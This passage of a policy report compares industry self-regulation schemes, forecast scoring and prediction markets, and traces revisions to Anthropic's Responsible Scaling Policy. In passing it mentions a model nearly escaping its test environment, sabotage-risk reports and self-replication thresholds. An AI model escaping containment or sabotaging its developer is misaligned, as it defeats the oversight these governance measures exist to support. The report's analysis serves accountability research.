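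The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent, though another method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so companies had more reason to take the safety practices seriously.

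In 2002, the association decided to require outside certification. Debra Phillips, who ran the programme, recalled that members debated this intensely. Some thought it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork. Others said nobody had shown that such systems improved performance. Members also complained about the cost during a downturn, when "the last thing any company was looking for was another audit". The supporters won partly because the public had little confidence in the programme and was calling for independent oversight. King, who had studied the programme's failings, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the industry had responded constructively to the research "after some initial resistance".

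Certification became mandatory in 2005, but it seems to have changed little. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison for accidents and also found no significant effect.

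The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but not that it polluted less. Power saw the same weakness in auditing generally. Members who had doubted that certification would improve performance were therefore largely right, though some may have raised the objection because they disliked being checked.

### Aviation reports that protect the reporter

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. According to Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2017), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, recounts that United had reported the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said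 it hadn't known what to do with the information.

The FAA wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it also punished pilots who broke the rules. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. The new system opened in April 1976 and was voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, according to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the system. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and replaces the airport with an imaginary one called ZZZ.

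Suppose a pilot accidentally strays from an assigned altitude, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the FAA will find out and suspend the pilot's licence. If the FAA could use the pilot's own report as evidence, reporting would make suspension almost certain, so a careful pilot would keep quiet. Under the NASA system, the FAA can't use the report that way, and if it learns of the mistake from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days. Reporting therefore reduces the risk of suspension from 10 per cent to almost nothing.

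The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. Even when it applies, the FAA can record that the pilot broke a rule. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report only because the FAA still punishes rule-breakers who don't.

Reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Some of that growth must have come from more air traffic and greater awareness of the system, but so large an increase would be hard to explain if pilots had expected punishment. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* also credits an industry-wide advisory committee that helped develop the system from the start.

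These reports don't create a legible track record of any pilot or airline. Nobody can use them to rank airlines, and a rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more honestly. To learn about hazards, the industry gave up the chance to find out who had caused them. An AI company might accept a similar system for near misses, such as a model that almost escaped its test environment, but still reject any record that would let outsiders judge its leaders.

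### Private grades for nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the public about every nuclear plant in the country, including those with good safety records. That December, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) presents INPO as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. The companies were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all.

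After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20, including staff on loan from other plants, spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing its findings. INPO then graded the site on a scale from 1, the best, to 5, which would mean shutting it down.

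Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. About 40 per cent of plants usually got a 1, the best grade, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums for plants with top INPO grades, and would have considered withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. By 2010, no company had left. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix its problems.

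INPO showed its influence most clearly at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The company didn't do enough to fix them, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, chief executives had good reason to take INPO's private grades seriously. But peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years, and it took a regulator with legal powers to shut the plant down.

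The public never sees INPO's grades. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep secret the safety reports it received from INPO (Environmental Law Reporter, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992). INPO argues in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that plant workers speak frankly only because they trust it to keep what they say private. It also tells members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits, so legal exposure was probably another reason for the secrecy.

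By most measures the plants have improved. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reported that a 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Safer operation was also profitable. An INPO executive told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

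The nuclear executives' behaviour complicates the claim about blame. They accepted a dated, specific grade that identified their own plant, and agreed to defend a bad one in front of the people whose opinion perhaps mattered most to their careers, but they would not accept the same grade in public. If AI executives were willing to show their safety failures to rivals but not to the public, fear of lawsuits or public blame would explain their resistance better than a desire to keep secrets from competitors.

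### Why these records lasted

| Record | What came before it | What outsiders can't see | What keeps companies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-option expense | Accounting scandals | Very little | Rules for listed companies |
| Criticisms of audit firms | Accounting scandals | Problems the firm fixed in time | Federal law |
| Responsible Care audits | Bhopal | Much of what auditors find | Membership of the trade association |
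| Aviation incident reports | Crash of TWA 514 | Who made the mistake | Nothing, but reporting protects pilots |
| Nuclear plant grades | Three Mile Island | The grades | Insurance, peers and the regulator |

A disaster or scandal preceded all five cases, so such an event may help to get a record started, but it can't explain why some cases worked better than others. Responsible Care has lasted as well as any of them. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 plants that undergo outside audits. The program may have lasted partly because the audits demanded so little, so how long a program lasts is a poor measure of its success.

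The nuclear and chemical industries both relied on peer pressure, but nuclear executives saw grades from trained inspectors, while chemical executives at first saw only companies' self-reports. Leaving the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would also have put a nuclear company's insurance at risk, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association would have lost little more than its membership. King and Lenox added that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, weaker competition because of government regulation, and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

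Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely for customers and staff. A private club that graded them would need to protect each company's technical secrets from the others, perhaps by using independent inspectors. It would also need a penalty for leaving, which could come from AI safety laws, or from insurers or large customers that refused to deal with companies outside the club.

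All these comparisons have a selection problem, because failed schemes tend to be written about less. If 100 industries set up private grades after a disaster and 90 dropped them within five years, scholars would mostly write about the ten that survived, and readers might conclude that private grades usually last. The oil spill commission was also looking for a model to copy, which would have drawn it towards successes like INPO.

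We mostly hear about the failure of voluntary schemes when it ends in a second disaster, so the National Commission's report probably leaves out schemes that were just as weak but luckier. The report gives two examples. In 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it during the financial crisis four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of it.

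The industries that adopt such schemes are also unusual. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. Companies in those industries have more to gain from being checked than companies the public already trusts. To find out how often resistance succeeds, a researcher would have to list the records that were proposed, including those that companies blocked before anyone kept them, and trace what happened to each. Without such a list, these cases can show how an industry came to accept a record, but not how likely the next industry is to accept one.

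## Records of forecasts in intelligence agencies, companies and AI laboratories

A forecast log is a dated list of predictions, each with a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Anyone can score a log with a short formula, but people who forecast for a living have often avoided keeping one.

### How to score a forecast

The usual formula is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, we subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, and square the result. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

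B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose Larkmoor's chief scientist gives three events chances of 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and only the second happens.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
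| **Average** | | **0.313** |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The chief scientist scored worse, almost entirely because of one confident forecast that was wrong.

A forecaster who wants a good score can do no better than report what they believe. If they believe the probability is p but report f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

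The forecaster can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is the penalty for misreporting. A chief executive who believes an event is 70 per cent likely but announces 95 per cent adds about 0.06 to their expected score, and may think that impressing investors is worth the penalty.

The formula needs a number for f and a definite 0 or 1 for o. The forecast "Larkmoor will soon build a model that can replace a scientist" can never get a 0 for o, because "soon" has no deadline. "Larkmoor might build one by June" gets an o in June, but "might" doesn't give a number for f. A scorer could choose a number, but the result would depend on the scorer's guess as much as the forecaster's judgement.

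### A serious possibility

In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the board that had worked on the text. He recalls in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 per cent, which startled the official because he had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their figures ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

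No attack came, so a forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.04, Kent's own 65 per cent 0.42, and 80 per cent 0.64. The sentence the board had agreed on could therefore count as a very good forecast or a very bad one, depending on which probability it was taken to mean.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave such words numerical meanings. "Probable", for example, meant about 75 per cent, give or take 12. Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed, and a group whom Kent called the "poets" opposed it. The poets thought that numerical definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the precise meaning anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers. He had also found that the eleven grades of likelihood in his first version were finer than the evidence could support.

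But Kent also described a less respectable motive, which he said he shared. When an estimate was difficult, he and other analysts looked for an expression that seemed definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". Kent wanted the chart adopted, so he had some reason to make the alternative look bad, but people rarely describe their own evasions this frankly. Competition and lawsuits can explain little of the resistance, because a secret government office has few rivals and almost nobody can sue it over a bad estimate. The remaining explanations are fear of blame and honest doubts about precision, and Kent's essay contains good evidence of both. By 1964, he had campaigned for a common vocabulary for 14 years without success, according to Heard's review of *War and Chance* in a CIA journal.

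### What happened when analysts were scored

The best-known scores for political experts come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on accountability is discussed above. According to the summary in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), Tetlock's experts beat undergraduates but did far worse than good statistical models. They were overconfident, and experience made no difference.

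Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament with more encouraging results. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. Some people were better than others, and their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. This consistency matters for track records because, if good scores were mostly luck, a leader's past forecasts would be little help in judging the next one, and it would be arbitrary to blame leaders for bad scores.

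Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts that 15 intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal versions of their reports but left the numbers out of the finished ones. Experts from outside their division judged what had happened.

The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074 for 1,514 forecasts. Someone who knew only what share of the events would happen, and gave that figure as the probability every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of their forecasts, and their main fault was too little confidence. When they gave an event a 75 per cent chance, something like 90 per cent would usually have been better.

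Even in this division, many forecasts went unscored. About 16 per cent used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. For about a fifth of those with numbers, the coders couldn't clearly say whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes counted the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent, the average score rose to 0.097, which is still very good.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may help explain why these analysts did so much better than Tetlock's experts. Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk, while the Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager. The analysts may also have had easier questions. One example is a forecast that neither of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, and forecasts like that are usually right. But a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill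 in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill.

Intelligence agencies seldom keep scores like these. Mandel and Barnes give some mundane reasons, such as that analysts rarely use numbers and nobody tracks the outcomes, and add that agencies may be apprehensive about what a scorecard would show. In this case, the analysts forecast well. Others might not do as well, since a division willing to write down probabilities for six years was probably unusual. Even analysts who expect to do well could dislike being scored, as the models of career concerns in an earlier section predict.

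Analysts put very few forecasts near 50 per cent, where no outcome looks like much of a mistake. This is a small piece of evidence that they were not only trying to avoid blame, since they would then have put many forecasts there. They were more cautious when a subject was difficult or important to policymakers, which may have been self-protection or just consideration for people about to act on the forecast.

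### Why weather forecasters put up with it

Weather services have routinely scored their forecasts for decades, and Mandel and Barnes cite meteorologists as an example of very well-calibrated experts (when they say 70 per cent, it rains about 70 per cent of the time). Meteorologists are presumably no more willing than intelligence analysts to risk being shown wrong, so the difference between the two professions probably comes from the nature of their work.

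A rain gauge shows by the next day whether a weather forecast was right, and the forecaster then makes another. One bad miss ruined the score in Larkmoor's list of three forecasts, but the same miss among 365 daily forecasts would add only about 0.002 to the year's average. Frequent results also give forecasters a chance to correct their mistakes while they still remember why they made them. Nobody holds the forecaster responsible for the rain, so a wrong forecast doesn't also count as a failed project. The scores may not matter much to the careers of the most visible forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson observed in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that television stations don't usually choose their weather forecasters for accuracy.

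The forecasting records of AI company leaders are harder to judge in almost every way. These leaders make few forecasts, some of which take years to settle, and they can influence the outcome. A chief executive who has predicted a new model by the end of June can make the forecast come true by releasing a bad model on time. Mandel and Barnes make a related point about medicine: patients who recover are unlikely to question their doctor's forecast, because they care about the treatment. Similarly, investors may not care that a founder's dates were wrong if the company did well.

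### Betting on the company's own projects

Some companies have let employees bet on future events in prediction markets. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 54 cents implies a probability of roughly 54 per cent. An engineer who knows that a project is late can bet against the deadline without having to say so in a meeting. The price is also a dated, numerical forecast that management didn't write.

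In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a materials conglomerate that they left anonymous but had named in a 2013 draft as Koch Industries.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main business questions | Company goals, deadlines, outside news | Weekly sales, possible car features | The economy, prices, politics |
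| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | About 25% lower | 8 to 9% lower |

The comparison at Ford is the hardest test, because Ford employs experts to forecast sales and plans production around their figures. But it covers only 13 weeks, and a gap as large as the one observed could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the "experts" were people who had helped set up the bets by choosing ranges or thresholds, perhaps without much effort.

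Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on the optimistic outcome, perhaps to impress management or perhaps because they believed it. Other well-informed employees bet against them and did better. The bias had mostly disappeared by the end of the period. At Ford, traders badly overrated car features that had only lukewarm support among employees. Koch's markets showed almost no bias.

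A prediction market price that embarrasses a company can be useful to it. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had tried and failed for six quarters in a row to fill a senior job, and that the people betting on it had predicted this. The executive joked about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans and filled the job that quarter.

But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. They write that one of those projects became a debacle most readers would have heard of, though they can't name it. These four anonymous anecdotes are probably the closest thing to direct evidence for the claim about blame in the literature on corporate forecasting.

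Most markets seem to have ended less dramatically. According to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), Hewlett-Packard's ended when its collaboration with academics ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Google's first market wound down because the market's founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Google employees started another in 2020, and more than 10,000 people made over 175,000 predictions on it. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives paid it much attention.

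### Hanson's explanation and its rivals

Robin Hanson, who did much to develop prediction markets, has tried to sell them to companies. He reports in Cato Unbound that the companies usually believed his claim that the forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested.

Hanson's explanation is that forecasts serve purposes besides accuracy. Leaders attract support by seeming impressive, and a clear record of their forecasts might show that they aren't. The manager of a large project has to hold together a coalition of supporters, which late bad news could break up. If the project fails, the company will look for a scapegoat, so the manager doesn't want a record showing that respected people doubted the project all along. Managers also like their staff to believe that a deadline is achievable but not certain to be met, because people may work less hard if they think the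 outcome is already settled.

The scapegoat argument is blame avoidance as this report defines it. The deadline argument is different, and a manager with nothing to hide could make it. Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand* quotes a newspaper's summary of Hanson's view that accurate predictions make managers accountable in ways many of them don't want. The summary omits this distinction.

The four closed markets fit Hanson's account, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest other possible reasons. Senior managers may already have known about the problems, so the market would mostly have spread the bad news to everyone else. A forecast of failure could also count as inside information, which would force the company to restrict employees' share trading or tell shareholders early.

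Hal Varian, when he was Google's chief economist, thought insider-trading law was the main obstacle to prediction markets inside companies. The questions Google most wanted to ask, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were so sensitive that anybody who looked at the market might become an insider. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, also argued that the rules may discourage companies from trying such markets.

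Low value is a duller explanation, and I suspect people underrate it for that reason.

 

Yagudin and colleagues wrote their review for a lending company that was considering a prediction market. They were much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than they were about why. They pointed to clumsy software and to the difficulty of writing questions that are precise, useful to managers and within the staff's knowledge. A market might also improve decisions by a fifth without anyone noticing. They also took Hanson's social explanation seriously.

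Institutions are similarly indifferent to public forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Why prediction markets are not popular* (2024) quotes Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish, who attribute the scarcity of public markets to a lack of natural demand, not to regulation. Part of their argument is that savers have no use for such contracts, which hardly applies to an office where employees bet play money. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current market, offers a more relevant comparison with Metaculus, a forecasting website where he used to work. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but they have had minimal effect on institutions. A forecast about a disease or a new technology seldom embarrasses a particular executive, so fear of exposure can't easily explain why institutions ignore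 it.

Koch's markets ran the longest of the three in the study. Nearly all of them were about outside events and so threatened nobody's project, which fits Hanson's argument. But the legal explanation fits equally well, because Koch has no publicly traded shares. Koch's markets may also have lasted because they needed only a few dozen hand-picked traders. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports a comment by Hanson that the companies in the study had discontinued their markets by 2015. If that includes Koch, even an accurate market that threatened nobody was eventually discontinued.

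A leader's personal forecast log avoids most of these difficulties. It needs no traders or special software, and the leader can leave out anything that would move a share price. Few of the reasonable excuses for dropping a prediction market would also justify refusing to keep a log.

### Dates from the leaders of AI companies

Leaders of AI companies make dated forecasts in public. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months (by September 2025), and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve.

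Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code we count. Amodei later said that it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Across the software industry, AI was still writing far less than 90 per cent of new code that September. Amodei gave no probability, but if we assume he meant 80 per cent, the forecast scores 0.04 if we count only Anthropic's code and accept his account, and 0.64 if we count everyone's. Kent's report on Yugoslavia described a clear event with unclear odds, whereas this forecast gave a clear deadline and percentage but left unclear whose code it covered.

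In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and said the company might totally fail. This was a target, not a forecast, since people often set targets they expect to miss. Google advised its staff to choose goals they would meet about 65 per cent of the time. The date has passed, but "intern" is too vague to settle whether OpenAI met its goal. Some people would accept a system that runs experiments designed by a human researcher, while others would want it to come up with the experiments. OpenAI could have avoided this disagreement by naming a set of tasks in advance and saying how many the system had to complete.

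Both men volunteered a date that could embarrass them, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim about blame. The evidence is weak because a forecast of rapid progress also attracts investors and staff and, Hanson would say, makes a leader look impressive. A forecast about safety would be a better test. Larkmoor's chief executive might enjoy predicting that its next model will write most of the company's code, but be much less willing to estimate the chance that someone will bypass the model's safeguards within a month of release.

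### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), relied on a forecast of how quickly dangerous abilities would appear as models grew. The policy measured growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.

The company had to test its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. The tests also had to trigger a warning early enough that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test is due by 396. If the gap really is sixfold, no model below 600 units is dangerous, so the company gets its warning in time. If the gap is only threefold, a model could become dangerous at 300 units, before the next test.

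In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It couldn't make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold requirement.

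The measure itself seems to have been flawed, because Anthropic had promised a forecast that nobody knew how to make. Anthropic admitted this publicly, along with other lapses such as finishing a round of tests three days late. A company preoccupied with avoiding blame would probably have changed the wording and kept quiet. The admission carried fairly little risk, though, since Anthropic also judged that none of the lapses had reduced safety much.

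Anthropic could still have made a checkable forecast despite this fault, because people use probabilities when they aren't confident. It could have published, say, a 60 per cent probability that the buffer would hold for its next model, then tested the model and scored the result. After several models, both Anthropic and outsiders would have had some idea of how well the company could foresee danger.

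### Is anyone publishing the scores?

It isn't clear that any AI developer publishes a scored log of its leaders' forecasts, including the ones that turned out wrong. Anthropic reports when it meets goals on its safety roadmap, but a Brier score can't be calculated for a goal stated without a probability.

When Google announced its second prediction market, it published a graph comparing the market's probabilities with what happened, but it kept most of the questions secret. The graph had so few labels that Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten couldn't tell whether the traders were overconfident or underconfident. It also pooled the bets of thousands of employees, so it couldn't show whether any particular executive had good judgement.

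Outsiders can log what a company's leaders say in public without the company's permission, but so far most of the money bet on the credibility of public claims has gone to other subjects. In Asterisk, Schwarz counted 184 betting markets on whether claims by governments and chief executives were credible, with $173 million in trades. About two-thirds of that money was on the Epstein files, and most of the other markets were about Donald Trump.

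## Comparing policy texts: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A company's leaders can decline to log their forecasts, but once they publish a safety policy, outsiders can compare each new version with the last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suits this comparison because it came out a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website with a note on each change. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years.

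| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer gaps between tests, fewer fixed test methods, a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two, a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders left out of the security standard |
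| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment removed, regular risk reports and public goals added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified, freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gains power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold rewritten again, fewer staff see full risk reports |

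### The promise and its escape clause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It combined filters on what users could get from a model with protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were for more dangerous models, largely undefined.

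The commitment always had an exception, which was narrow in version 1.0. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. It might lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a capability threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

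Suppose a rival of Larkmoor is about to release a model that helps novices make weapons and has only weak filters. Larkmoor would still have to hold back its own model under an exception like the first, but could release it under one like the second, provided it admitted what it was doing.

The idea of such an exception predates the wider wording. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) quotes a model clause that METR published in 2023. The clause would let a developer keep scaling up if other companies posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Readers of METR's post could see in 2023 that competition might lead a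 developer to exceed the limits in such a policy.

### Smaller changes before 2026

Version 2.0 loosened several other rules. Anthropic had to run full tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Previously, if a model could copy itself and survive on its own, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. Now that ability only prompted more testing. The company also stopped naming its tests in advance and dropped the sixfold buffer discussed in the previous section. But it added the threshold for AI research and asked outside experts for their views on its assessments.

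In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels. That may be true, but outsiders could easily have checked whether Anthropic kept the old promise. The new promise, to reconsider the whole list of thresholds after each safeguard upgrade, is harder to break.

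The May 2025 change was small but looks worse. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it began applying it.

Anthropic justified the looser standard by arguing that a weapons disaster would probably involve many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to make this possible than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. According to Karnofsky, staff had also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required Anthropic to prevent even a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. These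 are reasonable arguments, but Anthropic would have had less need to make them in May if it had been confident of meeting the old wording. It recorded the change publicly by amending a footnote.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

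Much of the stronger security went into the recommendations. These include protection roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research projects and central logs of all critical AI development work, but not reaching SL4.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match those competitors' level of safety before continuing.

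These conditions leave a large gap. If Larkmoor made the same promises and had two rivals at the frontier, one careful and one careless, it would have no duty to delay, because it wouldn't be in the lead and not all of its rivals would be careful. One careless company is enough to free all the others from that duty. Larkmoor would also judge for itself how careful its rivals were, from whatever evidence it could find.

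In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This gives outsiders little to check, since a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it.

Anthropic kept several duties. It promised to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and it retained the Responsible Scaling Officer role, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a ban on contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not assess "substantive outcomes", which is the limitation Power would have expected.

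Version 3.0 also keeps part of the old escape clause. It requires regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models. If the company thinks industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must explain that reasoning and describe what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve any report in which that argument plays a major role.

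### A threshold that kept moving

Since March 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research had been the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

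Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with a single one, set higher than the entry-level threshold. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the speed at which AI abilities improve. Doubling productivity might not be nearly enough to do that. If computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, the year's gain is ninefold, and fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

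Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If chip shortages would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed, even though the tools had doubled the pace. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

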